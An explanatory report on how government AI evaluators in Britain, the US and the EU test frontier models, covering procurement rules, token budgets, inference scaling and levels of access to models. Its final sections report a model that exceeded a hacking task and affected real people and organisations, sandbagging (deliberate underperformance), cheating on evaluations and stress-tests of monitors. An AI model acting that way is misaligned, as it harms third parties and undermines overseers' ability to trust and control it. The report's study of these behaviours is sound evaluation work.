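# Compute and procurement constraints on government AI evaluators

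## Who tests AI for governments and what a test requires

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Dangerous abilities include breaking into computer networks and guiding a novice through work on a biological weapon. Safeguards are measures developers use to try to keep users from such abilities, such as training the model to refuse. Developers also run these tests themselves, but a government test adds a second opinion from people who do not sell the model and may know things about real attackers that companies do not.

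Testing an AI model takes computing power, skilled people and access to the model. Money buys some of this, but a public body also has to follow rules on procurement, computer security and staff pay. The three main evaluators are in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and only the EU's can force a developer to cooperate.

### The three main bodies

The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It started work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name on 14 February 2025, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its account of its methods from before the change. It describes itself as a research organisation. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its developer releases it. It gets these models by collaborating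 with developers, and it does not claim, in its public description of itself, any power to make them hand models over.

The American body has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits President Trump's September 2026 order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*,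 2026).

CAISSI cannot compel companies to cooperate. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), does not authorize compulsory licensing, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that binding rules would have to come from Congress. Companies have submitted models anyway, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

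It is less clear who runs the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

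The European Union's AI Office is legally a function of the European Commission, the Union's executive, and not a separate agency. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* traces the Office to a Commission decision of 24 January 2024. Under the AI Act, the Office may evaluate a model when the developer has not given enough information to judge whether it has obeyed the law, or to investigate risks on a European scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may request access for these evaluations, and a developer that fails to provide it faces a fine. A decision requesting access sets a deadline, and under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach.

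These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use compulsion only if those fail, according to its explanation, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, a milder step than demanding access to a model, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

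Institutes from several countries also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which has published key practices and open questions for measuring AI, according to NIST.

### One test, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in four weeks, and an institute wants to know whether the model could break into a hospital's computer network with little human help. The hospital test is invented, but most of the steps below follow UK AISI's *Early lessons*.

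The institute first agrees with the developer which version of the model its testers will get, what they may do with it and for how long. A model that refuses to attack a hospital may still be capable of it, so UK AISI asks for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, as well as the version the public will use. More computing or staff cannot make up for a missing version, though negotiating access also takes the time of lawyers, security officers and technical staff.

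People do most of the work of choosing or building the tasks, and a sensible institute does this before the model arrives. Specialists describe a path from ability to harm, which UK AISI calls a risk model. In the hospital case, an attacker finds an exposed server, steals a password, moves through the network and reaches the patient records. The testers turn this path into tasks. Many use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find text hidden on a target computer, so that software can check the answer. Partial marks for each stage show how close a failing model came. Testers need more than one task because UK AISI found that results can vary greatly between areas of hacking. Some specialists may also need secret information about real attackers.

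The engineers then build the imitation hospital on machines cut off from the internet and from the institute's own systems, so that a model that attacks the wrong target does no damage. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the hospital, which runs mainly on ordinary servers. The model itself usually runs on the developer's expensive chips, and the institute sends it queries through an application programming interface (API). If the institute held the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it would need those chips too.

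A model alone only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next step. To find a model's full ability, testers try different scaffolds, prompts and settings, and may train the model further on similar tasks. This process, called elicitation, requires engineers to think of improvements, computing to try them, and enough access to the model to make them. Testers have to tune on one set of tasks and measure on another, or they could overstate the model's ability. UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach a model's full ability.

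The testers then do the runs whose results count. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers measure and price model use by the token. The testers set a token budget, the most tokens the model may use on one attempt before they stop it. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, as distinct from the computing used to train it.

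A single attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do, because the same model can fail a task once and solve it on another try. If it succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds one time in ten, a single attempt misses the ability 90% of the time, ten attempts miss it about 35% of the time, and thirty miss it about 4% of the time. More attempts also require more compute. Running fifty tasks ten times each, at two million tokens an attempt, takes a billion tokens.

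Then somebody has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and what the machines sent back. The score alone can mislead, because the model may have failed when a tool crashed, or succeeded because an engineer left the password in a file. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI research post that NIST features on the centre's page, discusses the second problem. Other models can sort the transcripts, which takes more computing, but people have to settle the hard cases.

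A success rate of 10% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. The AI Security Institute therefore gives the tasks to professional security testers, and has to decide how long they get, whether they may use the internet and how to keep them motivated. Uplift studies instead compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. These studies address the concern about misuse more directly, but they need many participants and careful analysis, and the institute considers it impractical to run one for every subject. CAISI's draft guidance on uplift studies is open for public comment until February 2027, according to NIST.

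The test ends with a report to the developer and the government. UK AISI drafts much of it beforehand, including the methods and the kind of headline claims to expect, which saves time and makes it harder to adjust the method to fit the result. People again do the work at this stage, which is mostly checking. UK AISI has described three tiers for the whole testing process, which it called a work in progress. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard test, with manual elicitation, takes one to two weeks. The deepest tests, in which experts probe the model at length, can take several weeks, which in the hospital case could use up all the available time.

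### When a test is credible

Even a careful test does not certify a model as safe, and UK AISI thought the science too young for that. A more modest standard is whether a reader has good reason to believe the finding. Four conditions matter for this:

- **Detection:** the test would have found the ability if it were there.
- **Independence:** the finding does not depend on the developer's word.
- **Timeliness:** the test finishes in time to affect a decision.
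- **Scrutiny:** others can judge how the testers did it.

The hospital test could fail on detection without anyone making a false statement. Suppose the testers stop each attempt at 200,000 tokens and accurately report that the model never reached the patient records, but it would have reached them with five million. The report would then understate what the model can do. This matters most for reassuring results, because a genuine break-in proves the ability on any budget, while the strength of a failure as evidence depends on the effort behind it.

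Testing is less independent when testers must rely on developers' claims that they cannot check. For example, a developer might supply a version of a model that it describes as free of refusal training when some of that training remains. The model could then underperform without the testers knowing why. Independent testers can still work with developers. UK AISI wants regular technical discussions with them and access to their internal results, to help calibrate its own. It also wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, because a developer that sees the questions could prepare its next model for them. UK AISI would still have to trust the developer to keep such a guarantee. The European Commission may instead require a developer to switch logging off.

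A test fails on timeliness if the institute finds the break-in on day thirty and the model went on sale on day twenty-eight. The finding could still help the government warn hospitals, but it is too late to change the release. Early preparation helps, and the AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar to the final one. How similar they have to be was an open question. Timeliness conflicts with detection because every extra round of elicitation takes days.

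Even if the institute does everything well, outsiders cannot check its work if it publishes only one sentence saying that the model poses no serious risk to hospitals. They cannot tell whether that finding came from a thorough test or from the 200,000-token test. But if the institute published everything, the tasks would lose their value and some methods would help attackers. UK AISI hopes to share enough to earn trust "without revealing our full testing methodology". An institute could also let qualified outsiders inspect what the public cannot see. The main complaint in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is the lack of such a check. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified standard for models' cyber abilities and decides which models meet it, and no outsider can catch an error.

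According to ABC News, CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed by November 2026, and Congress had been asking why since August. Outsiders cannot assess the tests without seeing them. NIST still lists new guidance from the centre and an item on a Chinese model that came out in August.

### Three sets of rules

A government evaluator is subject to purchasing rules, security approval and pay limits because it spends public money, holds government information and employs public servants. A private evaluator, such as a non-profit laboratory, does none of these things unless it takes on government work. Its funders and the developers whose models it handles also impose constraints, but it can usually renegotiate them, whereas an official who departs from a purchasing rule may be breaking the law.

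To prevent waste and favouritism, purchasing rules generally require a public body to show that it has money for the purpose, describe what it wants, let suppliers compete and keep records that would satisfy an auditor or a losing bidder. Unlike a private laboratory, a public one that runs short of computing during a test can buy more the same day only if it already has a suitable contract with room left in it. Buying expertise is similarly constrained. The European Commission has to choose outside evaluators through an open call or a procedure under the Union's financial rules, unless they already sit on its scientific panel. It may, however, keep a standing list from an earlier call and pick from it with no further selection, so the slow part of the process can be completed before an emergency.

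Security approval covers both machines and people. Before a US agency uses a computer system, an official must accept the risk in writing by signing an authorisation to operate. A programme called FedRAMP approves the security of cloud services for use across agencies. Staff who handle secrets need a security clearance, which requires a background check. In Britain, UK AISI follows the government's existing procedures for commercially sensitive information and adds other measures, such as code names for companies and a named list of people for each group with access. Private evaluators also need good security for unreleased models, but their own managers can decide when a new tool is safe enough to use, while a government tester may have to wait for approval from an official who isn't involved in the test.

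Pay rules tie salaries to grades so that public employees doing similar work earn similar amounts. Most white-collar employees of the US government are paid on a scale called the General Schedule, and the law caps its top rate. AI companies often want to hire the people who can build a good scaffold or spot a cheating model. A private evaluator can match a company's offer if its funders agree, but a federal manager hiring on the General Schedule cannot exceed the cap, even for the only engineer who knows how to run the test.

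## Experiments on how much computing a test needs

Until late 2025, a bigger token budget rarely changed the result of a test. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, plotted success against spending in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Every model did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving well before they reached the token limit. If that were still true, a few million tokens per attempt would be enough for the hospital test, and running the model would be a minor expense.

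Two 2026 studies by UK AISI suggest that this is no longer true for hacking. The evidence for other subjects is more mixed.

### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

UK AISI worked with the firm Irregular on the first study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March. Each tested frontier models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (rounds in which the model acts and sees the result). Because a model can only hold a limited amount of text at once, UK AISI's scaffold condensed the earlier part of the record (compaction) so that the model could keep working.

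When UK AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million, models solved about an additional 8% of its tasks. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, while older models gained less. Both generations used the same type of scaffold, so the difference probably comes from the models, although UK AISI could not precisely separate the effects of the models from those of the scaffold. It also made too few attempts to establish true success rates, so the 8% is a rough figure.

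The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget *B*. It is about *a* + *b* log₂ *B*, so each doubling of the budget adds the same *b* percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The gains have to shrink before the success rate reaches 100%, but testers can't tell where that will happen from results that are still rising steadily.

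Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain this line in terms of individual tasks. A model tends to solve any one task within a fairly narrow band of budgets, so its chance of success on that task follows an S-shaped curve. The bands differ between tasks, so the average over many tasks rises smoothly. Many short attempts are therefore a poor substitute for a long one. If the budget lies below a task's band, each attempt has almost no chance of success, and thirty attempts will probably all fail.

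### Mixed results in other subjects

AISI published the second study, *More compute, more capability*, in July. Much of its data comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a technical paper by UK AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). The researchers tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results from UK AISI's hacking tasks. Each model made ten attempts at each public benchmark task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right.

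Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the gain was about 22% up to 5 million tokens. The technical paper also compares the largest budget with the one that published tests typically use, and here the software gains nearly disappear:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical published budget (upper end) | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
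|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two sets of software results are compatible because the published tests with the highest limits already allow many millions of tokens. An evaluator that copied those limits would lose little measured performance, but one that stopped at 1 million tokens would lose a lot. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only twelve tasks and the gain varied greatly between models.

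On HealthBench, by contrast, no model gained much from a budget hundreds of times larger than usual. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can run a program or try an exploit and see what happens, but it has no similar way to check medical advice. None of the benchmarks measures how much a model can help with biological weapons, so it is unclear whether tests of that danger need budgets as large as hacking tests do.

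The gains also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they were not. Outside a test, people who ask a model a hard question usually have no answer key, but a hacker can get similar feedback by checking whether a stolen password works.

Other studies have found firmer limits on what extra computing achieves. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the performance of ten leading models plateaued as their runs grew longer. The study left out methods that compress the record of a run, whereas UK AISI's agents relied on compaction, and this difference may explain part of the disagreement. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an unnamed "Model E" that regularly ran out of tokens on the hacking benchmark Cybench. Much larger budgets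 barely improved its success rate, so running out of tokens doesn't always mean that a model needed more.

Readers cannot check this for most published scores. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their public benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### Time horizons depend on the budget

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. UK AISI assigns each hacking task a length, measures how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths, and fits a curve. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80% success. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an AISI post from before the July study, reported an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI had timed human experts on just over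 a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

UK AISI knew that the 2.5 million cap understated what models could do. It chose the cap because it wanted results it could compare over time, and because without it the newest models succeeded too often for a horizon to be calculated. With the cap, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon of frontier models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

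In the July study, the estimated horizon for frontier models was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. For models from the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at the higher cap and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. A government that uses such trends to decide how quickly hospitals must improve their defences would get a different answer depending on the token cap.

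The direction of this result is better supported than the 14-hour figure. When UK AISI published the earlier post, the longest task in the suite took people an estimated 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless UK AISI had added longer tasks by July, 14 hours is an extrapolation. According to the earlier post, GPT-5.5 solved five of those six long tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of 2 hours on the same budget.

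A difference in method may be part of the reason. The July estimates include a success only if it came within a given number of tokens, so one long run can provide results for several budgets. METR (2026) warns that these results can differ from those of separate runs at each budget, because an agent told it has a day may plan differently from one told it has a week.

METR has also had trouble keeping its tasks long enough. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of them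 useful, so for now an institute cannot replace the people who write its tests by spending more on tokens.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

UK AISI compared how long tasks take a person with how many tokens they take an AI agent, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, it used the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded. The tokens needed rise with human time as a power law, with an exponent that UK AISI puts at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would therefore need about five to ten times the tokens.

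Under a fixed budget *B*, an agent can finish only the tasks for which *c* × *h*^α is less than *B*. It can make a full attempt at short tasks but runs out of tokens on long ones, even if the model has the skill to finish them. For example, UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If tokens rise in proportion to time, that is 1.5 million tokens for each human hour, and a budget of 10 million would stop the agent after the equivalent of 6 hours and 40 minutes. The budget therefore causes failures mainly on the longest tasks, which determine whether a time horizon is 2 hours or 14.

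The law is only a rough guide for setting a budget. On five of the six longest hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 never needed more than 2.5 million tokens, about a fifth of what the rate from "The Last Ones" would suggest for eight hours of human work. UK AISI's own illustrations don't fit the exponent well either. In them, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, or hundreds of thousands. The illustrations would fit better if the exponent described how human time grows with tokens. UK AISI lists the detailed work as forthcoming.

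### What the tokens cost

At a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs cost from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Each run costs little, but a test needs many. If an institute gave one model ten attempts at each of 78 hacking tasks, the 780 runs would cost about $7,800 at UK AISI's average price, and $46,800 even at $60 a run.

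Suppose the tasks would take people weeks and each attempt uses a billion tokens. At $10 to $60 per 50 million tokens, a million tokens cost $0.20 to $1.20. The 780 attempts would use 780 billion tokens and cost between $156,000 and $936,000 for each model.

This calculation assumes that all 78 tasks need a billion tokens, that every attempt uses the full billion, and that the price per token does not change as runs get longer. It leaves out elicitation and runs that crash. The first assumption probably makes the total too high, because an institute would have only a few tasks that long. If eight of the 78 needed a billion tokens, those eight would cost $16,000 to $96,000. The $0.20 price is probably too low, because many of the runs behind the $10 average must have succeeded and ended early, so they cost more per token than the division implies.

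cybertronai's *Cost Rollup*, an itemised bill for a software project, provides a check on the assumed price range. A group of agents used 1.13 billion tokens for $3,879, or $3.44 per million. About 95% of the tokens were cached input, which is earlier text that the model reads again at a discount, so a billion-token run contains far less than a billion tokens of new writing. Cached input cost $1.50 per million tokens, compared with $15 for new input and $75 for output. UK AISI's budgets count input as well as output, and the 100-million-token budgets in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) explicitly include cached input. At $3.44 per million, the 780 long runs would cost about $2.7 million. A model at a third of these prices would cost about $1.15 per million, just inside the assumed range.

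Published benchmark costs vary even more:

- **Holistic Agent Leaderboard:** Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with 2.5 billion tokens. That is less than $2 a run but $16 per million tokens. The runs averaged only about 115,000 tokens, so they probably gained less from cached input. With more runs added since, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total at about $46,000, and the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks at about $800.
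- **MirrorCode:** In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. One run took 19 days and cost $2,600. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a program that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

A $2,600 MirrorCode run costs more than the worked example's upper figure of $1,200, while the $251 run is near the lower figure of $200. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI runs 30 tasks three times each and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. If every attempt used its full budget, the total would be 900 billion tokens, a little more than in the worked example. Many software benchmarks cap spending much lower, at around $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

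Very long runs are still unusual, but they also happen outside MirrorCode. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) reported an average of 31 million tokens per attempt on long software tasks and 877 million for the longest. The best agent solved 26% of the tasks.

The range from $7,800 to $936,000 is awkward for a public body. An institute may not know how many tokens a new model can use productively until the test has started, and by then it needs a contract large enough to cover them. Time is also a limit, because an institute can run many attempts in parallel, but more money won't necessarily make any one attempt finish sooner. A 19-day run would take up most of the four weeks in the hospital example, leaving testers little time to repeat it or read the transcript. Splitting the work into shorter attempts is becoming less useful, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally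 gain less from independent restarts.

### Computing that an evaluator has to own or rent

These prices are all for models that run on someone else's chips, but the evaluator still has to supply the test environments. McFadyen and colleagues gave each attempt at the software tasks its own isolated environment. Kapoor and colleagues spread their runs across hundreds of virtual machines, cutting the time from weeks to hours.

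An evaluator needs to own or rent advanced chips when it works with a model's weights. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models. An evaluator could instead pay a cloud company to run them, but it may not want to send secret test questions to a commercial service. Evaluators also use chips to train models further, for example to see whether a few days of training would remove a model's refusals. Safeguards research can involve training many versions of a model and attacking each one, which takes up chips even when no new release is being tested.

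The institute pays for this work by the chip and the hour, so a low price per token is a poor guide to its cost. UK AISI has access to a supercomputer, and one budget estimate for CAISI puts computing at 8% of the total. A body that only tests commercial models through an API could use far fewer chips, but it would depend on developers for any experiment that changes the model.

### Do bigger budgets measure money instead of risk?

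A model that needs $50,000 of tokens to break into a hospital is less worrying than one that needs $50, because fewer criminals can afford it. A test that records only whether the model got in doesn't capture this difference. On this view, a larger budget mostly shows what a rich customer can buy, and a modest cap is closer to what a typical attacker would spend.

Irregular's answer is to report the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $100. The cost per success is high at very small budgets because almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. UK AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks. A cost of $100 or even $600 per success would deter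 few criminals, although the real cost would be higher against a network with active defenders. The measure can't be calculated for a model that never succeeds, and testers still don't know whether a larger budget would have let it succeed.

The price per token is a poor substitute for this measure. In *OpenRUA* (2026), which tested agents on robot tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token price of three Anthropic models but cost the most per success, at $93.30. The other two succeeded more often and needed fewer turns, so Opus 5 cost $18.90 per success and Fable 5.1 cost $11.20.

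Falling prices also weaken the objection. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $50,000 break-in would cost less than $4,000 a year later. Roodman's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate for hacking could differ. Even so, a government that wants to warn hospitals in time has reason to look for abilities that are still too expensive for most attackers.

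Evaluators may not see the same savings. METR quotes research which found that a fixed level of ability gets much cheaper over time, while frontier performance keeps requiring more spending. An institute has to test this year's models, so it can't wait for their abilities to become cheap, as an attacker can.

Spending more on tokens also can't make up for everything a model lacks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every period of model releases, and that models trained with more computing score higher at any budget. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, points out that costs may rise because models take on larger tasks or because they use more computing for the same amount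 of work. If an agent uses 30 million tokens on an attack that would take an expert 20 hours, much of that use may be due to the size of the task.

The objection still holds for tests that report only the highest score. McFadyen and colleagues point out that tests with small budgets show what poorly funded attackers could do, while tests with large ones show what well-funded groups could do. A government needs results at both small and large budgets, along with the price of each.

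### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent attempts solve it, so a single lucky run isn't enough. For overall scores, they measure how fast the score is still rising at the budget limit and call the growth weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that measure, all ten models they examined on UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Three of five were still improving on "The Last Ones" at up to 100 million.

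Running short tests and extrapolating from them would use much less compute. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens per run, or up to about 27 billion tokens in total. However, the limited data made it hard to predict which new tasks the newer models would solve. An institute could use short runs to see that a model is better than the last one, but it would still need long runs to find out whether the model can now complete a specific task, such as breaking into a hospital.

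Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed team at the Chinese company ByteDance, gave agents 134 long tasks and predicted their average scores at 12 hours from the first 6.5 hours, with an error of less than one point on a 100-point scale. The prediction covered less than one doubling of the running time, while going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes more than four doublings of the budget. *EdgeBench* also found that individual tasks were noisy, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, which matters because the result of a safety test often depends on one such breakthrough.

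*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports a harder trial, in which forecasters saw the first 5% to 20% of a single run on an AI research task. None, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than assuming that the score would not change. Several runs of the same task were more useful, because they let the models rank tasks by how much room for improvement was left. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for this ranking rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. An institute could use such a ranking to choose tasks for its most expensive runs.

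Another approach is to make the tasks easier by giving models hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the results to predict benchmark accuracy better than a method based on the models' ability alone. This could help with tasks that a model never solves unaided, where a score of zero doesn't show how close it came. The evidence is still thin because only one of the five model families in the study was a series trained on the same data recipe.

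Testers can also stop runs that look likely to fail. *EarlyEval* (2026) does this by predicting the outcome partway through. It saved many tokens on three agent benchmarks while keeping success rates and rankings close to those from full runs. Stopping early is riskier when testers are looking for a dangerous ability. About 8% of UK AISI's hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and a predictor trained on earlier models could end those runs before the model succeeds.

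## What test records show about access to models

A large token budget lets an evaluator make more attempts, but only on the version of a model that the developer has agreed to share. The evaluator's access level is what it may see of a model and do with it. Many of the most worrying findings of 2025 and 2026 came from tests in which the developer allowed more than ordinary queries.

### The ladder of access

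Access levels form a rough ladder, from what any customer gets to what the developer's own employees get.

| Access level | What the tester gets | A question that needs this access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The public version, on a customer's terms | What can a typical user get from the product? |
| Higher usage limits | Many more queries, with no ban for suspicious ones | Does a failure appear once in ten thousand attempts? |
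| Visible reasoning | The working text that the model writes before it acts or answers | Did the model suspect a test, or plan something that its answer leaves out? |
| Versions without safeguards | A model without refusal training, or without the filters around it | What could an attacker do after getting past the safeguards? |
| Further training | The ability to train the model on new examples | Would a little training bring back an ability that the developer removed? |
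| Weights | The model itself, including its internal activity as it runs | Does the model react to signs of a test without writing about them? |
| Documents and staff | Internal results, logs, training records and interviews | Does the developer's public account match what it knows? |

A tester can have one kind of access to a model without the others. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, but the download doesn't include the developer's internal test results. A developer can also allow further training through an API while keeping the weights on its own machines.

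Any agreement on model access needs to define "without safeguards" precisely, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and also put filters around them to block such requests. Switching off the filters leaves the refusal training in place. In one of UK AISI's 2026 tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off still refused in 64% of runs.

Time before release varies separately from the level of access, because a developer can grant any of these levels for two days or two months. Outside reviewers have had from no time to more than 20 working days before a release. An institute given a version that never refuses for three days could run its automated tests but not a 19-day attempt at a long task. If it instead had two months but could only send ordinary queries, it could run the long attempt but would learn little about what the model could do if it didn't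 refuse.

Testers can also start early by testing a proxy model. In November 2025, AISI published tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

### What testers found at each level

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), which predates most of these tests, argued that auditors who can only send queries and read the answers will miss failures that auditors with access to the model's internals could find. It also argued that auditors should see documents such as training details and internal test results. The paper relied mainly on what researchers' methods could do in principle, and later government tests added concrete examples.

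The most serious incident came in July 2026, when UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with internet access, which was then standard in AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. With the safeguards on, it might never have got far enough for anyone to see this behaviour.

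UK AISI then investigated why by repeating the situation in simulations and reading the model's reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Someone who only asked it questions would have missed this behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from developers other than Anthropic.

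Training a model further can show whether a safeguard lasts. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect might not survive further training. Queries alone would have shown only that the models lacked the knowledge, which a reader could have mistaken for lasting protection.

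Training can also expose sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. In December 2025, UK AISI reported an auditing game in which one team prepared models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team used ten methods to try to identify the sandbagging models. The second team could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct example consistently brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The game used models that people had deliberately altered, and it is uncertain how well the result applies to a model that learned to sandbag in ordinary training.

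Some developers have also let UK AISI examine the internal systems they use to monitor their own models. AISI could not have reached these systems by querying a public product. In July 2026, it published early lessons from stress-testing such monitors at frontier companies.

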